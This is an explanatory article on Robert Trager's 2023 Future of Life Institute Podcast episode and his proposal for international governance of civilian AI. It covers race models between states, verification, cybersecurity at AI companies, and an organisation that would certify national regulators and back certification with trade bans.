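# Robert Trager on international AI governance: the 2023 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode

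## What is the episode about, and who is Robert Trager?

*Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* is an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, released on 20 August 2023 and lasting 1 hour, 44 minutes and 17 seconds. The host, Gus Docker, interviews Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies how states communicate, compete and reach agreements. They discuss how governments could govern artificial intelligence together and how well AI companies protect the systems they build. The episode previewed *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a report by Trager, Harack and colleagues that appeared later that month. The report proposes an international body to certify the quality of countries' AI oversight, with trade in AI products depending on certification.

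The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from powerful technologies, including AI. It makes grants, runs educational programmes and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. FLI, which hosts the podcast, had its own position in the debate, and five months before the episode it had published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

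FLI divides the recording into twelve chapters, which fall into four parts.

| Part | Chapter | Starts at | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and incentives | The goals of AI governance | 0:00:00 | 8:38 |
| | Incentives of governments and companies | 0:08:38 | 10:20 |
| | Benefits of regulatory diversity | 0:18:58 | 9:52 |
| | The track record of anticipatory regulation | 0:28:50 | 9:05 |
| Rivalry between states | The security dilemma in AI | 0:37:55 | 8:25 |
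| | Offence–defence balance in AI | 0:46:20 | 7:07 |
| | Failure rates and international agreements | 0:53:27 | 7:06 |
| Checking and security | Verification of compliance | 1:00:33 | 7:17 |
| | Controlling AI supply chains | 1:07:50 | 5:57 |
| | Cybersecurity at AI companies | 1:13:47 | 7:43 |
| The proposal and objections | The jurisdictional certification approach | 1:21:30 | 7:10 |
| | Objections to AI governance | 1:28:40 | 15:37 |

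Some of these titles use technical terms. Anticipatory regulation means writing rules to guard against a harm before it happens. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper, and verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. The certification scheme takes up only seven minutes, near the end. The closing chapter, on objections, is more than twice that length and the longest by over five minutes.

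FLI's page for the episode has a description and these timings but no transcript. The arguments attributed to Trager below therefore come from the August 2023 report, his papers and his other interviews, not from the recording.

### From diplomacy to AI

Trager studied war and diplomacy before he worked on AI. According to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he has a first degree in philosophy from Middlebury College, a master's from the London School of Economics and a doctorate in political science from Columbia University, which he received in 2007. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says he then held faculty positions at Yale and a fellowship at Harvard, and became a professor of political science at UCLA. He was also assistant director for research at the Burkle Center for International Relations from 2017 to 2021.

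His first book, *Diplomacy* (2017), is about whether governments learn anything from talking to each other. This is a puzzle because a foreign minister who privately promises restraint loses nothing by lying, whereas a state must commit resources to move troops to a rival's frontier. In *ISSF Roundtable 11-16*, a collection of scholarly reviews of the book, Maddux explains that Trager used two datasets of British Foreign Office communications between 1855 and July 1914, and case studies that include the negotiations before the First World War. A second book, *The Suffragist Peace*, written with the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart and published in February 2023, is about how women shape the politics of war.

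Trager's work on Victorian dispatches is relevant to AI governance. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) summarizes his research as the study of how states form beliefs about one another's intentions. Any agreement on AI raises the same problem, because a government that promises to hold its companies to a safety standard must convince other governments that have good reason to doubt it.

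Trager, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe wrote a 2022 working paper on races to develop risky technologies. In July 2023 Trager was one of two dozen co-authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed case for regulating the most capable models. The August report lists him at the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation that spun out of Oxford in 2021. GovAI describes him as its International Governance Lead.

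Trager is now best known as co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford Martin School announced its launch on 4 September 2023, fifteen days after the episode appeared, in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023). Three weeks later the School published a job advertisement, *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which names Trager as co-director of the "recently formed" centre. He still co-directs it, alongside Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. The Initiative works on both the technical and the policy side of AI governance.

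Trager did not treat the August 2023 proposal as final. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three ways of governing AI internationally: a regime to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a regime built on verification, and an international monopoly. They concluded it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

### Standards, licensing and liability

AI governance means the laws, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use AI, including treaties, technical standards, company policies and the habits of regulators. Trager and colleagues describe their proposal as extending a "standards, licensing, and liability regime" to the global level.

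If a company is training a model that might help someone design a poison, a standard would specify which tests the company must run and what result counts as too dangerous. Licensing would require the company to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases the model. Liability would make the company pay for any damage afterward, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. A standard without enforcement is only advice, and liability works badly by itself when the possible damage is more than any company could pay for.

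The poison is plausible. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that small changes to an existing system for designing molecules had made it design dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it produced 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) summarises the argument of *Frontier AI Regulation* for going beyond voluntary measures. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to prevent misuse of a model once it is on the market, and it is hard to stop its capabilities from spreading. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models capable enough to pose risks to public safety. The claim about unexpected capabilities is the most contested. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that sudden jumps in ability are largely a product of how researchers measure it. Trager and colleagues accept much of this, but answer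 that models can still surprise their makers, especially when others build on them after release.

Training an advanced model takes far more compute (computing hardware and processing) than running one, so few organisations can create such a model, but many could use a copy. Copying one is easy because a trained model is essentially a digital file. Trager and colleagues infer that rules have to apply before and during training, when there are few companies to watch and no model has leaked yet. How well those companies protect their model files therefore also affects public safety.

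Licensing favours companies large enough to cope with it. Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, made this complaint about an agreement on testing new models that governments and companies reached in November 2023. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called it the result of a year of lobbying by the largest AI firms, who feared "homebrewed competitors". The complaint is exaggerated for a voluntary agreement, but it is a fair worry about compulsory licences. Trager and colleagues partly answer it by suggesting that a carefully designed cap on training compute would affect only the leading firms, since nobody else can afford to train at that scale. But they also point out that better algorithms can drastically cut the compute needed for a given level of ability. A fixed cap would then miss dangerous models trained with less compute, and lowering the cap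 over time would start to restrict the small firms it was meant to spare.

### Why civilian AI comes first

Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI, meaning all AI except that built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They do not consider military AI less dangerous, because armed forces control most of humanity's most destructive capabilities and competition between them can be much fiercer than competition between firms. They add that states that have fallen behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. As an example of the risks states will take, they cite the Manhattan Project scientists, who went ahead with the first nuclear test despite seeing a small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

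They argue for starting with civilian AI partly because private industry was producing the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models by 2022, whereas nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes. The US government invested an estimated $3 billion in AI that year, against about $47 billion from US firms. Development was also concentrated in a few countries. Stanford's annual AI Index counted sixteen significant machine-learning systems from the United States in 2022, eight from Britain and three from China. Rules for companies would therefore have covered most cutting-edge AI, though Trager and colleagues add the caveat "at least for now".

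The rest of the case is about what was politically possible. China, the EU, the US and the UK were all discussing domestic rules for AI, and international rules could build on them. Arms control, by contrast, is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues want talks on military AI to go on in parallel, but see no reason for civilian rules to wait for them. They also expect civilian rules to have some military benefits. Military technology relies largely on civilian components and supply chains, so safer civilian AI should make military AI more reliable. Inspectors who gain experience with companies could also use it later to inspect militaries.

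This is a sensible order of work, but the boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear than it sounds. The definition depends on who builds a system and under whose authority, while elsewhere in the same report the distinction depends on the context in which someone uses it. A commercial model that a defence ministry buys off the shelf is civilian by the first test and military by the second. And if the test is authority, a government can move a project outside the civilian rules by taking charge of it.

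### The debate in mid-2023

The episode came out at the end of several busy months for AI governance. On 16 May 2023, a US Senate committee held a hearing on rules for AI, and international governance came up several times. On 22 May, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear facilities. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be made a global priority. Dozens of leading AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. The British government announced on 7 June that it would host a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, addressed the Security Council on the subject. Guterres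 was also convening an advisory board to set out options for global governance by the end of the year.

Trager and colleagues wrote that even the people calling for international governance had only "nascent ideas" about what would be feasible. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, looking back on the year, wrote that governments and companies felt pressure to act but had few concrete proposals. The best-known proposal was OpenAI's. Trager and colleagues considered an "IAEA for AI" desirable, but it would cover military as well as civilian uses, and they expected it to take prolonged effort. Their own plan was meant to be quicker. They wanted a global summit to agree on milestones for an international regulator, with the structure of the regime settled within six months.

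Britain held its summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the results were more modest. According to Science in Parliament, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the need for international collaboration. Eleven governments and eight companies agreed to work together on testing new models, and Britain founded an AI Safety Institute. None of these measures set a timetable for an international regulator. Trager still praised the British government for a "real show of leadership". He had particular hopes for a scientific report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to chair. He thought it could do for AI something like what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, if it worked faster.

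Several of Trager's Oxford colleagues thought the summit had focused on the wrong risks. Lulu Shi of the Department of Education said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance technologies that punish people from marginalised groups. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the organisers had in effect ignored a large body of research on the known risks of existing systems. The criticism also applies to the August report, which concentrates on frontier AI too. Trager and colleagues chose that focus because states' interests overlap most on public safety, and they say the same system could deal with other harms, including algorithmic bias, once governments agree on them. That may well be the right political approach, but it means that the harms governments disagree about will be addressed last.

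John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, expected the declaration to remain largely symbolic unless governments turned it into regulation. He thought the summit's biggest achievement was perhaps China's participation, because there could be no meaningful global regulation without China.

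## Why would rival states and companies accept common rules?

A government that accepts common rules gives up some freedom to favour its own industry, and a company gives up some speed. Trager and colleagues argue that the gains outweigh these losses, at least where public safety is at stake. But even when everyone benefits if all obey a rule, each party can still do better by breaking it.

### What states and companies would gain

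Leading AI states want the technology to be safe and want to keep selling it abroad. States without a leading AI industry also want safety, as well as better access to the technology. All of them find AI hard to regulate because a product may depend on models and components from several countries, and a national regulator can barely inspect it without relying on standards enforced elsewhere.

Many governments also want a say. In *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?*, a 2024 interview for IGCC, Trager said that governments across much of the world worry about falling behind and having no voice in decisions that affect them. Earlier that year, in Just Security's *How Should the World Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, he said that he could not see how most countries would get either a voice or access without some global framework.

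Companies have a commercial interest in common rules. Adapting a product to each country's rules is expensive, and a company under strict rules would like its foreign rivals to face them too. Trager and colleagues note that this wish for a "level playing field" probably helped win US industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Something similar happened with AI. The US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report customers, including foreign ones, who train large models. If the French developer Mistral trained such a model on Amazon's systems, Amazon would have to tell the US government. By Trager's account, the French government responded with a "bracing statement" and Amazon called the plan a terrible idea. But Amazon added that if it had to report customers, an international regime like the one in finance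 would be better than an American rule.

Companies also have reason to fear each other's accidents. The disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the reputation of nuclear power around the world, including that of operators who had done nothing wrong. Trager and colleagues expect a major AI failure to frighten investors and the public in the same way. A company therefore has good reason to want rules for its rivals, but much less reason to be careful itself, because it keeps all the savings from skimping on safety and shares the reputational damage with the whole industry.

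Trager told Just Security that many company leaders seem to trust themselves to make a safe product but worry about "the other company". He accepted that others support regulation for the sake of profits, or to get milder rules than they would otherwise face. Governments depend on the industry for information, which gives companies many chances to shape the rules in their favour. He thought governments should worry about this without dismissing every proposal a company supports.

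### The temptation to weaken the rules

A government that thinks lax regulation will help its companies may relax its rules, and others may follow to protect their own companies. Trager and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Trager later saw signs of it in the EU's AI Act. In the IGCC interview, he said European politicians found strict rules easy to support while the leading companies were American, but once Europe had promising "national champions" of its own, there was an attempt to weaken some of the rules. This reading is plausible, though he admitted it was cynical.

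Companies face the same temptation. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model of three AI companies that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but the fastest is most likely to win the market, so each company gets the full benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the added danger. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

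The 18 months and the 75% should be read cautiously, because they come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model is more useful for comparing cases than for its absolute numbers. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. If every company must use a quarter of its compute for safety but can still race, the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Testing and licensing standards may therefore achieve less than their supporters hope, unless they also delay dangerous models.

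Rival companies have already shown that they will sign a common text when it requires little of them. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, although the audits could make them more careful.

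### Does everyone need the same rules?

Countries can have good reasons to regulate AI differently. The EU gives more weight to privacy than the United States does, and a single global rule would have to override one of those preferences. Different rules also let governments learn from each other's mistakes. The first version of the EU's AI Act classified systems by their use, which worked badly for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so legislators had to create a separate category for them. The United States instead concentrated on models trained with a great deal of compute. If every country had copied the first European draft, they would all have had the same gap in their rules and no alternative to compare them with.

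But a trained model is easy to copy and move. Letting countries experiment with regulation is less attractive if a mistake in one can harm people in all the others.

Trager and colleagues reject "one-size-fits-all" regulation. They propose minimum standards for shared risks, beginning with threats to public safety, and would let governments add stricter rules and keep their own policies on matters such as privacy. This is sensible, but the minimum has to be high enough to matter. States that want weak rules will argue for a low one, and negotiators who want every important state to join will be tempted to agree.

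By early 2024, Trager thought the hard part was still to come. He told Just Security that governments agreed to an extraordinary degree on principles but had barely begun to discuss how to act on them. He compared this to the point in climate policy when governments had accepted the problem and had to decide on measures.

### Has regulating before the harm worked?

Common rules have a poor record, at least for weapons. The best candidate for a success is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of an entire class of weapons. But the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme after joining, and the United States did not give up much. Trager explained in the same interview that the Nixon administration regarded biological weapons as a poor country's nuclear weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it could ban biological ones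 and keep its advantage.

The clearest failure is the attempt to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons. When Trager described the talks, they had produced no binding agreement of the kind campaigners wanted, which he blamed on resistance from the main producers. He also could find no convincing case of major powers limiting their own development of a military technology for which they had no substitute. If he is right, advanced AI is close to the worst case, because it has military uses and no substitute.

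This strengthens the case for starting with civilian AI, where companies want foreign markets and governments have something to trade. Trager also thought governments could borrow from nuclear policy by trying to stop dangerous systems from spreading and agreeing on how they may be used. The leading powers could do both without giving up the technology.

Some of the best arguments against early regulation draw on points Trager himself has made. In the IGCC interview, he said that standards bodies usually distil existing knowledge, but the knowledge needed for AI safety standards does not exist yet. Regulators had used model size as a measure of danger because they had nothing better, and experts had been wrong about how quickly AI would improve. Rules written in these conditions could burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones, and an international agreement would be especially hard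 to correct.

Another argument for waiting holds even if AI keeps improving quickly. People and organisations change slowly, and that may limit how fast AI has effects more than the technology does. Governments would then have time to see how people use AI before setting detailed rules, and could do more good in the meantime by preparing hospitals, power grids and public agencies for failures.

This argument is strong for harms that arise as AI spreads through the economy, but weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use a copied model without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise their work. If Trager is right about Europe, waiting also has a political drawback, because rules become harder to pass once a country has valuable companies to protect.

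One compromise is to build the capacity to regulate first and settle the details later. In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls this "radical optionality". Governments would, for example, hire technical staff and require more transparency and reporting, without committing to rules too early.

Trager's priorities had moved in a similar direction by 2024. When Just Security asked him for one thing governments should do that year, he suggested defining the levels of danger at which companies must take extra precautions, since the companies' own policies were vague about them. By June he was describing a regime of international standards, reporting of large training runs, and audits of countries. He welcomed the promises that companies, including China's Zhipu AI, had just made in Seoul to set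 danger thresholds. But he did not want regulation to end with voluntary promises, and noted that companies had not always given government safety institutes the access to models they had promised.

### Why defensive steps look threatening

States may have to fight each other, a problem that companies mostly don't have. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to keep them from the Chinese military, and has subsidised chip factories at home. China has invested heavily in making its own. This is a security dilemma, in which each government can sincerely call its policy defensive, but each has made the other more anxious to get ahead. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the two countries will probably intensify as the technology nears artificial general intelligence, meaning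 AI with broadly human abilities.

The dilemma is usually worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. AI makes those preparations hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. The drug-design system that proposed VX is another example. Its makers had trained it to avoid toxic molecules, and they only had to reverse that preference to make it find them, so any improvement at avoiding such molecules also made it better at finding them.

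It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe point to a disagreement about cyberweapons. Ilai Saltzman thinks these weapons favour attackers, while Rebecca Slayton thinks they favour defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have tried to reconcile the two views with a model in which growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. If AI follows that pattern, the early years are the most dangerous, and an agreement that only gains time would still be valuable.

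A shift towards attack could be disastrous even if nobody wanted war. Stafford and colleagues consider an AI system that could locate a rival's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the rival might launch them while it still could.

### Why the state in second place may be the most dangerous

Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when states deploy a dangerous technology too early. Two states compete for a decisive advantage. Each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every round. It then chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

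Winning is worth 0 and a disaster is worth -1 to each state. Losing is worth between 0 and -1, and the size of that loss is called enmity. Enmity between Britain and the United States is low because Britain would not much mind if the United States developed a new weapon first, whereas Russia would mind a great deal. Because enmity is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

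A simplified single round shows why a state might gamble anyway. Suppose the state in second place will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing, in which case it loses. With enmity at 0.1, waiting costs 0.1. Deploying costs 0.1 for the risk of disaster plus 0.05 for the risk of losing, so the state waits. With enmity at 0.6, waiting costs 0.6 and deploying costs only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the state gambles. The general condition, where *d* is the chance of disaster, *w* the chance of winning and *e* the enmity, is

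*e* > *d* / (*d* + *w*).

With these odds, the state gambles once enmity exceeds 0.2.

Now suppose the trailing state catches up. It can build something just as powerful as before, but with a better understanding of the risks, so the chance of disaster might be 1% instead of 10%. It also has a reasonable chance of winning without taking a large risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Those who are level have little reason to cheat and those who are far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can still win, though only by cheating.

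This holds only when enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. When the rivals are less hostile, the weaker state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. The leader may also rush to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster.

In the model, safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state in second place holds back. A discovery that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk, even though each deployment would be safer, because the second state would no longer hold back. Larger improvements can still reduce the total risk. Reducing enmity never makes matters worse in the model, which is a good argument for institutions that help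 rivals trust each other.

The leading state could also share other discoveries with the state in second place if that state gives up one dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. It needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more by keeping the bargain than by breaking it. When the prize for winning is very large, however, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate.

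Both models leave out a lot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state knows exactly how advanced its rival is, which real governments rarely do. Better information could lead states to relax if they learn they are far apart, or to sacrifice safety to win if they learn they are close. Stafford and colleagues also focus on the least dangerous outcome that rational players could reach, and real states could do worse.

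There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The results did not support the predictions registered in advance. Players took similar risks whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. There was much stronger evidence that players were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so. This gives modest support for common rules,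 since it suggests that one side's risk-taking encourages the other's. However, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas Stafford and colleagues worry about a disaster that everyone would share.

### How much cheating can an agreement survive?

Some agreements work well despite regular violations. If twenty factories promise to stop polluting a river and one cheats, the river is still much cleaner. An agreement to prevent a catastrophe is different, because a single violation may be enough to cause it. Trager and colleagues list the consequences of violations among the features that should shape an AI agreement, and they think violations involving advanced AI could cause large-scale harm.

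Suppose twenty companies are subject to a rule, and each has a 5% chance of seriously breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If any violation would cause a disaster, that risk is far too high. To keep the annual risk at 1%, each company's chance of a violation would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is a hundred times lower.

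But if only one violation in a hundred led to disaster, the original 5% rate would already keep the annual risk at about 1%. Much of the disagreement about how strict AI rules should be is over what share of violations would lead to disaster, which nobody knows. Risk also accumulates over time. Gan calculates that a 1% risk each month amounts to about 11% over a year.

Strict agreements are also harder to reach when violations are easy to hide. A nuclear explosion is difficult to miss, Trager pointed out to Just Security, but a government can claim that a human was controlling its autonomous weapon, or that its AI system was not of the restricted kind. Governments that expect their rivals to cheat and deny it will refuse to accept the limit themselves.

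## How would certifying countries instead of companies work?

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would assess how well each country regulates civilian AI. Regulating companies would remain each government's job. Certified countries would trade freely in AI with one another and refuse AI products from uncertified countries. The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, so the pressure to join would come from its members' trade laws.

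Other certification schemes deal directly with companies. The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for sustainable timber, independent auditors check forestry companies against them, and certified wood can sell for more. This works less well when the people at risk are not the customers, as with a model that helps someone make a poison. International auditors inside the leading AI companies could also pass secrets to rivals. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspections to each company's own government, which can also penalise the company. However, a careful company in a badly regulated country would lose foreign markets, though it would have a good reason to lobby for better regulation.

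### From minimum standards to import bans

Leading countries would first set up their own AI regulators and help other countries build similar agencies. A group of governments would then found the IAIO, which would work with regulators and companies on minimum standards for AI developers, data centres and the regulators themselves. They could draw on many existing standards. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and say companies are unsure which to follow.

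Each government would put the minimum standards into national law, in a form that suited its legal system, and its regulator would apply them to companies. The IAIO would check both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, so a country with an excellent law could still fail certification if its regulator had no staff who could test models.

Countries that could not afford such a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for them, but would still have to impose the penalties themselves. Outside inspectors might also be more convincing. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of an elevator company. If the owner of the house had done the inspection, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

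Certified countries would allow an AI product into their markets only if every country in its supply chain had a certificate. Suppose a French hospital wants to buy Canadian software that reads X-rays, and the Canadian company built it on a model from an uncertified country. France would have to keep the software out, even though Canada has a certificate.

Certified countries could also refuse to sell chips and models to uncertified ones. Exporting countries already coordinate this way over goods that could help someone build missiles or chemical weapons. They tell each other about risky sales, and a "no undercut" policy makes it hard for a buyer refused by one country to buy from another.

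### When would a country want a certificate?

The incentive to join depends on how much trade a country would lose by staying out. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a country earns 10 a year from AI exports and would have to pay 3 a year to meet the standards. If certified countries buy 20% of its exports, staying out costs it 2, so it does not join. If they buy 40%, staying out costs it 4, so it does. The tipping point is 3/10, or 30%. In general, a country joins for the sake of its exports when

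certified countries' share of its AI exports > cost of compliance / AI export earnings.

A country that earns only 2 from exports would never join just to protect them, because even a ban by every other country would cost it less than compliance. Withholding chips could persuade it to join, but only if losing the chips cost it more than 1 on top of the lost exports.

A large home market makes the incentive to join weaker still, because safety rules apply to a country's whole AI industry while an import ban affects only its exports. Suppose compliance costs 5% of all AI sales. A country that sells 10 at home and 10 abroad pays 1, and joins once certified countries buy more than 10% of its exports. A country that sells 190 at home and 10 abroad pays 10, as much as it would lose if all its exports were banned.

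The scheme most needs the United States and China as members because they have the most advanced AI. But their large home markets make trade pressure weakest on them, so they would have to join mainly because they wanted other countries to follow the same safety rules. If they did join, other countries would have a powerful incentive to do the same, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025).

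### Why would members enforce the bans?

Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too. If a country stops buying cheap AI services from an uncertified neighbour, its own businesses pay more, while every member benefits from the added pressure. Each government would therefore rather leave the punishing to the others. This free-rider problem is a common reason governments enforce international agreements weakly.

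Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. In the example above, it might save 1 by buying the cheap services but lose 4 in exports. Enforcement would become the default, and governments that wanted to spare a violator would have to act together to change the rules.

Trager and colleagues say that this reverses the usual logic only "to some extent". The qualification matters because somebody still has to withdraw the certificate of a member that ignores the ban. That would be easy if the member were a small country, but if it were the United States, every other member could lose a major market. Some of the free-rider problem would therefore return when IAIO members had to decide whether to penalise another member.

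The stricter version is also fragile. Suppose certified countries buy 40% of the exporter's AI, and one large country accounts for 15 percentage points of that. If the large country leaves, the share falls to 25%. Staying out would now cost the exporter only 2.5, less than the 3 it pays for compliance, so it leaves too. That weakens everyone else's incentive to stay. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The regime might then fall back on voluntary bans, if it survived at all.

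*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting the scheme with "just a few major players". They would have to be major, because in the example another country has no commercial reason to join until the founders buy 30% of its exports.

### Evidence from aviation, shipping and finance

Governments already certify each other in several industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits national regulators and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of the standards, and China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the licences meet them. The FAA also does its own assessments, so the United States does not have to rely entirely on ICAO. Countries that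 fail can get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from four countries provided training there.

Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its members but cannot punish them. Ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that break the rules, and ships that use those countries' ports risk expensive inspections elsewhere. Parts of the IMO system also require members to write enforcement into national law, making the IMO the closest precedent for the condition Trager and colleagues want to attach to certificates.

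The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It checks whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws achieve eleven practical outcomes, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that many countries that are not full members adopt the standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

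Trager and colleagues cite civil aviation's safety record as a sign that such regimes succeed. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Even if traffic had grown only a thousandfold, accidents per passenger would have fallen by a factor of about 1,800. But 1944 was a wartime year, and aircraft and navigation improved greatly afterwards, so comparing the two years cannot separate ICAO's contribution from these changes. Trager and colleagues themselves attribute much of aviation safety to national regulators, airlines and airports.

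The other statistic is that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence for the proposal because it suggests governments will change their rules when an international body grades them. It does not show that money laundering fell, and Trager and colleagues admit that the amount of laundering is hard to measure. AI certification could have the same weakness if countries passed the required laws but their companies still released dangerous models.

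Broader evidence on treaties supports the proposal only indirectly. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. The review covered 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those governing trade and finance. But a trade treaty differs from a safety treaty enforced through trade restrictions, since countries may obey a trade treaty because trade makes them richer.

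The review's more relevant finding is that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve treaties in other fields, such as the environment and human rights. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, likewise say only that enforcement "could" make such treaties more effective. The review also found that successful treaties work more through shared norms than through long legal processes. The enforcement finding modestly supports the use of penalties, but the finding on norms suggests that an IAIO would also have to persuade governments that the rules are worth following.

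### Who would run the IAIO?

Before this proposal, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) had suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, with the same initials, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. It would begin as an informal forum of governments that issued non-binding standards, and might gain firmer powers later, as the postwar trade agreement known as GATT grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO). They also thought an existing body, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), could fill this role instead.

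Erdélyi and Goldsmith preferred to start softly because governments did not yet agree on what to regulate. They also warned that when powerful countries force rules on weaker ones, the rules lose their legitimacy and the resulting changes are at best symbolic. This is a serious problem for a scheme that relies on import bans, because a government that joins only to keep its export markets has a strong incentive to pass the required law and then neglect it. Audits of enforcement would catch some of this, but countries would resent the audits less if they had helped write the standards.

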